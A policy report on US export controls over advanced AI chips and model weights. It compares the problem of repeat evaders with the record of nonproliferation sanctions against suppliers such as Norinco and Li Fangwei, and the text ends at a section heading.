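# Designing sanctions against repeat evaders of export controls on AI chips and models

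## AI export controls and the firms that repeatedly evade them

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, design most of these chips, so American rules reach most of the world trade in them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

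Some firms supply controlled AI chips to buyers who have no licence, and some continue after the government catches them, at times through a company with a new name. A "repeat evader" is a person, firm or network that evades export controls again after an earlier violation, penalty or listing. This is a working definition, since no single statute defines the term.

### Which chips need a licence, and for whom

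BIS ranks chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a pending bill that builds on the BIS chip categories, sets a general threshold of 4,800 and lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute, has a TPP of about 16,000, calculated from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 750 H200s with about 12 million TPP.

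Whether a chip needs a licence then depends on where it is going and who is behind the purchase. The strictest rules cover Macau and "Country Group D:5", the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo: China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. They also apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places, so an exporter needs a licence to send that company chips in Frankfurt just as in Shenzhen. Evaders therefore most need to hide who owns the buyer. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for these licences. Crowell & Moring's commentary on the guidance, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advised clients to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of every customer.

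The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. A reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or a transfer between two users inside one country can need a licence. A foreign direct product rule also extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without such a rule, much of the system would fail, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American firms design.

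In November 2026 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS said it added the first five countries because of diversion, in which a controlled item goes to a user or place other than the one the exporter declared or BIS licensed.

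The controls are meant to keep compute (the processing power of AI chips, whether owned or rented) away from Chinese developers of the most capable AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the target as models for "military and civilian purposes". Because civilian models are included, the controls also cover companies whose business is search engines or online shopping. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended that breadth at a hearing in January 2026, arguing that private Chinese companies buy chips for applications that end up helping the military. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced the pending chip bills as a way to turn trade and technology into weapons.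 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed tighter controls on the commercial ground that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market.

### What the government can do to a named party

A licence requirement does little to stop a firm that never applies for one, so the government also acts against named parties. BIS has two measures for this, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, can freeze a party's assets.

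| Measure | What it forbids | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Sending the listed foreign party specified US-controlled items without a licence | Exporters, resellers and, in some cases, foreign manufacturers, in any country |
| Denial order (BIS) | Any part for the named party in trade in items under US export control | The named party, and anyone who would trade in such items with it |
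| Blocking sanctions (OFAC) | Dealing with the party or with its property, which is frozen wherever US law reaches it | US persons, including banks |
| Secondary sanctions | Nothing directly; they threaten penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party | Foreign firms and banks, even where the dealing has no US connection |

Suppliers can still apply for licences to export to companies on the Entity List, and many have succeeded, so the common term "blacklist" overstates the list's effect. Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reported that US agencies decided 242 applications to supply listed Chinese companies from January to March 2022. They approved 192, worth over $23 billion, denied 19 and returned the rest without action. The Commerce Department answered that most of the exports were low-technology, that exporters tend to apply where they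 expect to succeed, and that licences often go partly unused. An entry's effect on a company depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it, while the policies attached to other entries are far more lenient.

BIS can also extend the reach of an Entity List entry. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a Footnote 4 designation, which applies an additional foreign direct product rule to the listed party. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries outside the United States, which make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a BIS licence to send finished chips to those 13 entities or anyone acting for them.

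### The evaders, and why they come back

Most public information about evaders comes from American prosecutors, and much of it is allegation. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reviews three cases from 2025 that show how ordinary the businesses can look.

A broker brings together a buyer who cannot get a licence and a seller who has chips, and may never handle the goods. A server reseller buys machines and sells them on in the normal course of trade, so its unlawful sales are mixed with lawful ones. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network in what it called Operation Gatekeeper. The network had elements of both. Prosecutors say it exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The defendants included the chief executive of an IT company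 in Virginia and the owner of a technology company in New York. One defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

A front company is a firm used to hide the real buyer or user. In a November 2025 case, the alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that ordered AI chips despite having no legitimate role in the chip industry. Another example came a year later, in licensing records that Mast's committee released. Nvidia's licence applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fakes. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) says New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership ties to firms already under US sanctions. If the reporting is right, sanctioned owners had returned under new names and reached the official licensing channel. Mast spoke of BIS having approved sales through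 the two companies only as a possibility.

Data-centre operators are harder to classify. They keep the chips outside China and sell Chinese customers remote access, which lets them use the chips over a network without ever possessing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best ones. For years much of this business appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it did not write an express licence requirement for data centres that serve such customers on a large scale until November 2026. Renting out chips in 2024 was therefore not obviously evasion. US officials suspect Megaspeed,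 a Singapore company, of a clearer violation, which is taking delivery of chips and passing them on to China.

A seller of model access resells accounts or connections to closed AI models, which run on the developer's own servers, to customers the developer refuses to serve. It sells no hardware. Reselling access may breach the developer's terms without breaching any export control.

Money is one obvious reason evaders return. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of that number. A shortage of lawful supply on that scale leaves room for a large mark-up, but the prosecutions reveal payments, not profits, so the margins can only be inferred.

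A listing or a fine applies to a particular legal entity, and forming a new one also costs only a few hundred dollars in most American states. ALX Solutions, the California company in the third of the 2025 cases, was formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it allegedly later exported.

Detection is slow. Prosecutors say the ALX scheme ran from October 2022 to July 2025 and the Janford scheme from September 2023 to November 2025. Congress has responded by raising the BIS budget by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026. At least $10 million of it was for enforcing the end-use and end-user rules on advanced chips, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The chips in Operation Gatekeeper were worth about 16 times that amount.

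Morrison Foerster mentions no earlier penalty against any of the defendants, so the dates in these cases show how long a scheme can run before a first charge but give little evidence of how soon an evader starts again after one.

### Licences for the H200

The rules have been tightened and loosened repeatedly, which makes it harder to say who has evaded which rules. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that approved customers in China could buy some chips directly, and a formal rule followed on 15 January 2026.

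That rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fit under those limits. Case-by-case review is no promise of approval, and the applicant has to certify a good deal:

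- The United States has enough of the product, so that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from the shipment, or will do so before export.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

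The applicant must also name any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is located there. These conditions make the exporter do the first inspection, and their value depends on how well BIS checks the exporter's answers.

The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips, to reexports from third countries, and to Chinese-owned companies outside China. As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at its subsidiary in Singapore. A separate presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The administration used this tariff to collect the share of H200 sales that Trump had said the government would receive.

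Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in a statement (BIS, 2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Most of the experts and members of Congress at a House hearing that week were sceptical.

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these controls, to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved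 chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and one of its subsidiaries had approval for a similar number from AMD.

Few of the approved chips seem to have been delivered. The committee's records list these orders as "not shipped". Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China altogether. Chinese restrictions were part of the cause. In January Chinese customs had reportedly halted clearance of the H200 for a time, and officials had told companies not to buy it unless they had to. The 879,868 figure is therefore good evidence of what the US government was willing to permit, but not of how much computing power China gained.

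### Three bills in the defence package

Congress is close to writing chip controls into statute. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland wrote in a report carried by Business Standard that this was the last approval the bills needed from the lawmakers in charge, and that the bills had changed little by then.

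The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but a few days before Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require its cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can do it. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on those countries' toolmakers.

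The Senate text of the AI OVERWATCH Act, dated April 2026, would require a licence for every covered chip sent to a company from China or another country of concern. BIS would have to send each proposed licence to Congress at least 30 days before approving it, with a certification that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence or surveillance work of such a country. The bill would ban exports of the most powerful chips to these buyers outright. It would also terminate every existing licence to send them covered chips, and if that clause is still in the bill, whatever remains of the 879,868 approvals would lapse on enactment.

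The April text contains no sanction aimed at repeat evasion. It would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act, so that act's ordinary penalties would apply to first and repeat offences alike. The later version may differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and provisions against remote access that the White House helped to add. Neither Eastland nor The Korea Times mentions a penalty for repeat evaders in any of the three bills, though the Chip Security Act could make evaders easier to find.

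The final wording was not yet available as of 5 December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said that the text might appear that weekend and that the defence bill might be combined with a government funding bill due by 11 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Lawmakers were still arguing over the war with Iran and, as Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports, over military cooperation with Israel. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law.

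### What remains of the controls on models

The AI Diffusion Rule created a control, under the classification 4E091, on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. BIS never enforced the control, and the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed both the classification and the foreign direct product rule that went with it. A developer no longer needs a licence under 4E091 to send such weights abroad, so when officials and journalists speak of export controls on "chips and models", as they often do, the word "models" is now imprecise.

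Some indirect protection remains through the controls on chips. Mayer Brown notes that a company seeking H200s in China to sell AI services must commit not to transfer model weights without disclosing it. Under the November rule, an exporter may also need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer, even a non-Chinese one, is training advanced models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight expects this to lead to much closer checks on customers.

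Neither covers a firm that copies a closed model by collecting its outputs, a practice called model extraction or adversarial distillation, which separate bills in Congress address. For now, calling that firm or the reseller of model access an "export control evader" mostly means that the US government wants to stop its conduct, rather than that it has been found to have broken a BIS rule.

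## What sanctions on repeat weapons proliferators achieved

Since at least 1991 the United States has sanctioned foreign firms that supply other countries' missile, nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Many of these suppliers are Chinese, and most of what they have sold in recent decades is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Some kept selling despite repeated sanctions, which makes them the closest precedent for firms that keep evading the chip controls.

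### How the Nonproliferation Act works

President Clinton vetoed one version of the main law in 1998 and signed another in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs 'Iran Nonproliferation Act'*. The signed version, the U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* (2000), covered transfers to Iran and, in a separate part, American payments to Russia's space agency. Congress later added Syria and North Korea, and the law is now called the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act.

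Every six months the president must send two congressional committees a report naming each foreign person about whom there is "credible information" of a transfer to or from one of the three countries. Most of the items that count are on five international control lists, but an unlisted item also counts if it could contribute materially to a missile or a weapon of mass destruction.

Congress deliberately set a low standard of evidence. The House committee that reported the bill explained "credible information" as information believable enough for a reasonable person to see a substantial possibility that a transfer took place. Most other US nonproliferation sanctions also require a judgement about why the buyer wanted the item, but the State Department, which exercises the president's powers under the Act, can include a supplier in the report without one.

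The penalties are mild by comparison. The State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) sets out what six suppliers received in January 2026:

- US government agencies may not buy anything from them.
- US government agencies may not give them assistance.
- The US government may not sell them arms or defence services.
- They can receive no new individual licences for US-controlled exports, and existing ones are suspended.

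These measures last two years and extend to the successors and subsidiaries of a named company. None of them freezes money or stops a private American firm from buying the supplier's ordinary goods. They therefore affect a supplier only if it does business with the US government or needs products subject to US export controls.

The State Department may also impose no sanctions if it explains the decision to the committees in writing. The Act exempts suppliers that did not know what they were transferring, or whose goods made no material contribution to a weapons programme. It also exempts suppliers whose transfers followed the guidelines of an international control regime that their government belongs to, and those whose own government has already imposed "meaningful penalties". That last exemption lets a government shield its companies from American sanctions by punishing them itself. The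 Act sets no heavier penalty for a second offence, so a repeat supplier gets the same measures for another two years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the results in *State Should Minimize Reporting Delays That May Affect Sanctions on Trade* (2015). From 2006 to May 2015, State sanctioned 82 foreign persons under the Act, 17 of them more than once. China had the most sanctioned persons, with 22, followed by Iran with 17. The totals for each round of sanctions add up to 82, which suggests that GAO counted a supplier again each time it was sanctioned. If so, there were at most 65 different suppliers, and at least a quarter of them were sanctioned more than once.

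State can sanction a supplier only after naming it in a report, and the reports came very late. Officials grouped cases by calendar year and sent nothing to Congress until they had settled every case from that year, so one diplomatically awkward case could delay all the others. Sanctions followed, on average, 28 months after the end of the year in which State had learned of the transfers, which was longer than the sanctions lasted. For the 2011 cases, the Deputy Secretary of State alone took more than a year to review the recommendations.

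The delay also makes the number of repeaters hard to interpret. The Act does not require State to report the same transfer twice, so a second sanction normally means a second transfer. But that transfer may have happened before the first sanction took effect, in which case it is not evidence of whether the first sanction worked.

State officials told GAO that the threat of a sanction can be as effective as the sanction. While preparing a report, they sometimes alert the supplier's government, which may stop the trade before the case reaches Congress. GAO replied that a threat carried out three or more years later may lose credibility. Both points are plausible, but neither agency gave a count of the transfers that threats had prevented.

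Some suppliers have almost nothing to lose under the Act. One of the six named in January 2026 was the foreign affairs bureau of North Korea's Second Academy of Natural Science, which had also been named in an earlier round of sanctions reported by HSToday, a security news site. As a North Korean state body, the bureau has no American government contracts and little prospect of an American export licence.

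### What asset freezes added

President Bush signed the White House's *Executive Order 13382* (2005) in June of that year. It imposes blocking sanctions on the suppliers, which freeze their assets and ban dealings with them. OFAC administers the sanctions. They therefore cover a dollar payment that passes through an American bank, even when the buyer and seller are both abroad.

The order covers anyone who has contributed materially to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or who poses a risk of doing so. It also covers anyone who supports such a person, and anyone owned by, controlled by or acting for a party whose assets are frozen. Ownership is the important ground for repeat evaders because, once the Treasury has frozen a parent company's assets, it can freeze those of a new front company by showing who owns it, without proving another weapons-related sale.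 The government gives no advance warning because the owner could move the money at once. The freeze has no expiry date.

The first eight targets were state bodies and companies in North Korea, Iran and Syria. One of them, the North Korean arms exporter KOMID, had been put under missile sanctions repeatedly over the previous ten years. *Stopping Funding of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Werner, 2006), testimony given for OFAC eight months after the order, describes how investigators went from those eight targets to others linked to them. In October 2005 they added eight subsidiaries of KOMID and of another North Korean conglomerate, and in January 2006 two Iranian companies, one of which had moved millions of dollars for Iran's atomic energy agency.

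Werner argued that one-off designations achieve little, and that OFAC had succeeded by sanctioning the same network repeatedly as it changed its methods. He drew on other programmes, such as those against drug traffickers, and spoke for the agency that runs them, so his testimony is better evidence of how OFAC intended to use the order than of how the order affected weapons suppliers.

The United Nations sanctioned North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in 2017. In February 2020 US prosecutors charged people linked to the bank with moving more than $2.5 billion through over 250 front companies, some of them in China. A network of that size must have been expensive to maintain, so the sanctions probably raised North Korea's costs. But if the charges are right, a great deal of money still moved through the network.

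### Norinco and China Great Wall

By early 2005, US officials were calling a handful of Chinese suppliers "serial proliferators". Pinkston (2005), in *China's Proliferation Practices and Its Role in the North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, named five companies and one individual that the United States had sanctioned at least four times each. He cited a February 2005 speech in Tokyo by John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, as the source of the phrase.

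Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, received its six sanctions in less than two years. The first came in May 2003, for a reported series of dual-use sales that could help Iran's ballistic missile programme. The sales may have included maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. Three more sanctions followed in 2004 under the Nonproliferation Act. Lieggi (2010), in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, counts eight sanctions between 2002 and 2005.

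At the time of the first sanction, Norinco did about $100 million of business a year with the United States, and observers expected the loss to hurt. Yet Pinkston reports that the company's profit rose 25 per cent to $7.5 billion in 2004, although the news report he cites has "revenue" in its headline, which is more likely. Either way, $100 million was at most about 1.3 per cent of Norinco's revenue that year.

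China Great Wall had a foreign business to protect, as the only company that Beijing allowed to sell commercial satellite launches abroad. It had launched 27 foreign satellites since 1985 and had just agreed to build and launch one for Nigeria. The United States had sanctioned it four times over more than a decade, twice in 2004. The December 2004 sanction covered alleged transfers to Iran between 1999 and mid-2004. If the allegation is right, the first sanction, imposed years earlier, had not deterred the company.

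In September 2004 the United States extended its sanctions to the New Era Group, the parent conglomerate of both companies, and all its subsidiaries. New Era called the charge "outrageous and unjustified".

Norinco then changed course. It worked with the Chinese commerce and foreign ministries to find gaps in its export compliance, hired outside experts to train staff, and began to present its system as a model for other Chinese companies. In 2008 US officials publicly recognised these efforts and predicted that other firms would follow. According to Lieggi, few of the large state companies did, and several kept complaining that the sanctions were unfair. Her account of reform is about Norinco, and she mentions China Great Wall only as one of the companies that Washington had sanctioned repeatedly.

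Norinco's conduct seems to have improved, but it is unclear by how much. A compliance department is evidence that a company wants a clean reputation, but a company can have one and still make the occasional forbidden sale. The American praise is stronger evidence because US officials had intelligence on Norinco's exports, though they also wanted other companies to follow its example and had reason to be generous.

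### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a trader from Dalian, China, who sold missile components directly to Iran's missile developers. *China's Nuclear Forces* (Lincy, 2021) lists gyroscopes and accelerometers (sensors used in guidance), high-strength alloys and graphite cylinders among his goods. He shipped them through a group of front companies in China. His regular customers included the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which builds Iran's solid-fuelled missiles and was one of the eight original targets of Executive Order 13382.

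In 2009 New York prosecutors indicted Li on more than 100 counts of falsifying business records. By October 2013 he had reportedly earned more than $10 million from missile-related sales to Iran since that indictment (Bowen, Stewart and Salisbury, 2013). A second indictment followed in 2014. Between 2010 and May 2019 the State Department sanctioned him twelve times, more often than it had sanctioned Norinco.

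None of these measures appears to have put Li out of business. Lincy cites a 2018 study suggesting that he was still trading in Dalian, with relatives helping to run the front companies. In 2019 the State Department concluded that his supplies had improved the accuracy, range and lethality of Iran's missiles. The United States had asked China to intervene, but there is little sign that it did.

The $10 million figure is uncertain because it comes from press and official reports, and nobody outside the network has seen its accounts. Nobody knows what Li would have earned without the indictment either. He may have lost customers, paid more to move money and charged Iran more to cover the added cost. The case does show that a trader can stay in business despite a dozen sanctions if he remains in a country that will neither arrest him nor close his companies.

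The case of another Chinese supplier, Sihai Cheng, shows how much avoiding arrest depended on staying in China. From 2005 to 2012, Cheng sent thousands of parts to an Iranian firm in the uranium enrichment programme, including hundreds of American pressure sensors that front companies in China had ordered by posing as the end users. British police arrested him in London in 2014, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors accused Zongcheng Yi of a similar scheme, but he was presumably in China, and in August 2020 they moved to drop the case, apparently because they saw little chance of arresting him.

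### Why Norinco changed and Li did not

The obvious explanation is that Norinco had American customers and wanted to keep them, while Li sold to Iran and had no use for US government contracts or export licences. Lieggi similarly suggests that the sanctions worked on a few companies that "saw value in the US market".

Dependence on American business probably does not fully explain why Norinco rebuilt its export procedures and Li kept evading sanctions. American sales had been only 1 per cent of Norinco's turnover, and the company grew strongly in 2004 without them. Companies rarely make such changes to recover so small a share of sales. Li also depended on American banks, because he needed dollars. His 2014 indictment concerned payments he had moved through those banks by hiding behind companies whose names they did not recognise.

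The argument is stronger when it is based on a company's whole international business and its ability to hide. Bowen and his co-authors found that China's large state-owned companies were determined to protect their business abroad, at least by showing in public that they complied. A sanction can alarm banks, partners and customers in many countries. Norinco could not escape this by changing its name, because it had factories, brands and decades of contracts under the old one. Li's assets were his contacts, which he could use equally well under any company name.

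Even a company with plenty to lose may be sanctioned repeatedly. Wuhan Sanjiang belongs to one of China's biggest state missile groups and should have had plenty to lose. In 2011 it exported six heavy lumber transporters to North Korea, which turned them into mobile missile launchers. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2017 for selling Iran more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors, and the State Department sanctioned it again in 2020. Bowen and his co-authors suggest that one reason may be that subsidiaries often know less about export rules than their parent companies.

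The behaviour of Zibo CHEMET, a private company, is even harder to explain by exposure. It made glass-lined reactors, which can produce ordinary chemicals or chemical weapons, and sold them worldwide, including in the United States. The US government sanctioned it four times for trade with Iran. In late 2007 or early 2008 it sent another shipment without a Chinese export licence, probably to Iran. This time the US embassy passed the details to the Chinese government, and China's commerce ministry fined the company about $60,000 and considered banning it from exporting controlled goods. According to Lieggi, Zibo CHEMET started working with the ministry on a compliance programme only after this, and that seems to have spared it the ban.

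The Zibo case points to the main rival explanation, Chinese government policy. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, had stopped authorising sales of complete missile systems by the mid-1990s, and published comprehensive export controls in 2002. Sanctions on Norinco cannot have caused these changes, because they came before its first sanction in May 2003. The Chinese state also appoints the managers of the big arms companies, which gives it a direct way to change their behaviour that it lacks with private traders.

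Policy and sanctions are hard to separate, however, because American pressure was one of the reasons China changed its policy in the 1990s. Congress had also made nuclear cooperation with China conditional on assurances about proliferation. Pinkston reports that the Chinese foreign ministry sometimes stopped exports that Chinese law allowed, because they might have led to US sanctions. In those cases, the government acted on a threat against a company. But Chinese arms control officials also complained that sanctions made their work harder, especially when Washington shared too little evidence for them to investigate.

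Private traders escaped partly because China had limited means of enforcement. In 2010 the commerce ministry had only eight to ten people working on export licences, and most violations were civil matters that ended in small fines. This cannot fully explain why Li escaped, because US officials had named him to Beijing many times. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in 2017 that a government that neglects such a problem for 20 years has chosen to neglect it. Chinese officials have replied that the intelligence they receive is often incomplete and that American sanctions on Chinese companies are illegitimate.

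Norinco and Li differ in size, ownership, foreign business and ability to hide, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these factors. But together with Zibo CHEMET and Wuhan Sanjiang, the cases suggest that sanctions worked best where the supplier could not easily disappear and its own government was also willing to press it. Exposure to the American market probably helped with Norinco, but the evidence does not show that such exposure is enough on its own.

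Norinco also had more to gain than Li from giving up the trade. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarizes research on deterring states and lists three conditions for success: the threat must be credible, the cost must outweigh the benefit, and the target must believe that it can avoid sanctions by holding back. The third condition applies to companies too. Norinco's penalties under the Act could lapse after two years, and US officials publicly praised its reforms. Li faced criminal charges that would not lapse and would have remained even if he had given up the trade.

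### Sanctions that never had to be imposed

In all these cases, the threat of sanctions had failed to stop the supplier. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such cases give a misleading picture of how well sanctions work.

Suppose the United States credibly threatens sanctions against any country that starts a nuclear weapons programme. Governments with a lot to lose will not start one, so the United States will never need to sanction them. Those that go ahead are mostly governments that expected the penalty and decided to bear it, so sanctions on them will usually fail. A study that looks only at imposed sanctions will therefore find many failures and miss the cases where the threat worked. Researchers call this a selection effect.

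Nicholas Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law, US sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. Brown University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start one.

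In a roundtable that the academic forum ISSF published on Miller's later book, the reviewer Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing. His conclusion still calls for caution, because the number of countries is small and dependence on the United States often means military protection as well as trade. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the countries that gave up their efforts, relied on the United States for their security. They may have feared losing that protection far more than any economic penalty, and no sanction on a trading company carries a comparable threat.

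If the argument also holds for companies, the Nonproliferation Act has worked better than its record suggests. Exporters that value their foreign business may have quietly refused Iranian orders, leaving people like Li on the list. State officials would then be right that threats work. But Miller's evidence is about governments. A similar test for companies would have to compare firms that had much to lose with firms that had little, including the many that never sold anything to a weapons programme. Without that comparison, deterrence that the record doesn't show is only a reasonable possibility.

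The evidence on buyers is less encouraging. Bowen and his co-authors, who did fieldwork in China and spoke to officials involved in intercepting shipments, describe a shift in supply from large state companies in the 1980s and 1990s to small and medium-sized private firms. These newer suppliers often act as distributors for Western manufacturers and sell parts just below the licensing threshold. Some officials estimated that up to 90 per cent of goods for the banned programmes of Iran and North Korea passed through China. Their estimate is an impression unsupported by shipment data, and they see mainly the cases that come to their attention.

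Lincy reached a similar conclusion eight years later from trade records, court files and United Nations reports. The shift may partly reflect success, since Chinese state companies no longer sell complete missiles or unsafeguarded nuclear material, and a private trader in sensors cannot replace them. Sanctions and policy changed who sold to Iran and what they sold, but did not end the supply. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in these transfers, while companies in China remain Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology.

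### What carries over to AI chips

The chip trade is likely to shift from large suppliers to small ones in the same way. A server manufacturer with a global brand resembles Norinco, so a sanction, or the fear of one, should strongly influence it, whereas a broker with a rented office and a new company name resembles Li. If sanctions deter only the large manufacturers, the trade will move to the brokers, and sanctioning their companies one at a time will be slow. This is a strong argument for being able to sanction a new company because of who owns or controls it, as Executive Order 13382 allows.

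The speed of sanctions matters more for AI chips than it did for missile parts. A design improvement that Iran's engineers learned from Li's components stays useful for years, whereas AI chips become outdated as new generations appear. If the government sanctioned an evader 28 months after learning of a diversion, much of the chips' most valuable use would already be over. But a developer that wants to keep up has to buy again with every generation, which gives investigators more chances to catch evaders.

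The greatest advantage of AI chip sanctions over the older cases is the small number of chip makers. China had thousands of exporters of dual-use technology in 2013, and many could supply Iran with goods made entirely in China. A few American companies design most advanced AI chips. Losing access to US-controlled products hardly affected Li, but it could put a chip reseller out of business, provided that manufacturers and distributors can recognise the reseller under a new name.

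The quantities are also much larger. Operation Gatekeeper alone allegedly involved at least $160 million worth of chips, while Li reportedly earned $10 million over about four years. Fines and forfeitures that would ruin a dealer in missile parts could be an ordinary business cost for a chip smuggler. But partial enforcement is also more useful when the quantities are large. A few boxes of good sensors can help a missile programme a great deal, so stopping half the shipments may achieve little. Training the most capable AI models, however, takes thousands of chips, and a developer that gets half as many has roughly half the computing power.

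The Chinese government's help seems to have mattered a great deal with Zibo CHEMET, but it will be harder to get for chip controls. Beijing had agreed in principle that Iran and North Korea should not receive nuclear weapons technology. It has never accepted that Chinese companies should go without American chips, and it has no reason to punish those who bring them in. Singapore and Malaysia, through which some of the chips pass, are more promising partners. Exempting companies that their own government has already punished, as the Nonproliferation Act does, would give such countries a reason to bring cases themselves.

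Miller's results are the least applicable to AI export controls, because they concern states that had not yet begun a weapons programme, while China already has a large AI industry. If his findings are any guide, the threat of sanctions may keep some banks, data centres and server makers out of the illegal trade, but it will not persuade Beijing to give up advanced AI.

The missile cases offer little guidance on rented chips. Iran had to take delivery of a gyroscope before it could put it in a missile, so every sale involved a shipment that someone might intercept. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it remotely, and the company that owns the chip may have imported it lawfully. The Nonproliferation Act covers services as well as goods, which offers a model for drafting, but the best-known suppliers sanctioned under it shipped goods.

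## Deciding who counts as a repeat evader

A sanction reserved for repeat evaders needs a rule for identifying them. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what counts as a violation, how many violations make someone a repeat evader, whether the evader must have known what it was doing, and whose record each violation goes on. BIS and OFAC already make similar decisions when they list companies and set fines, but the two agencies make them differently.

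### What counts as a violation

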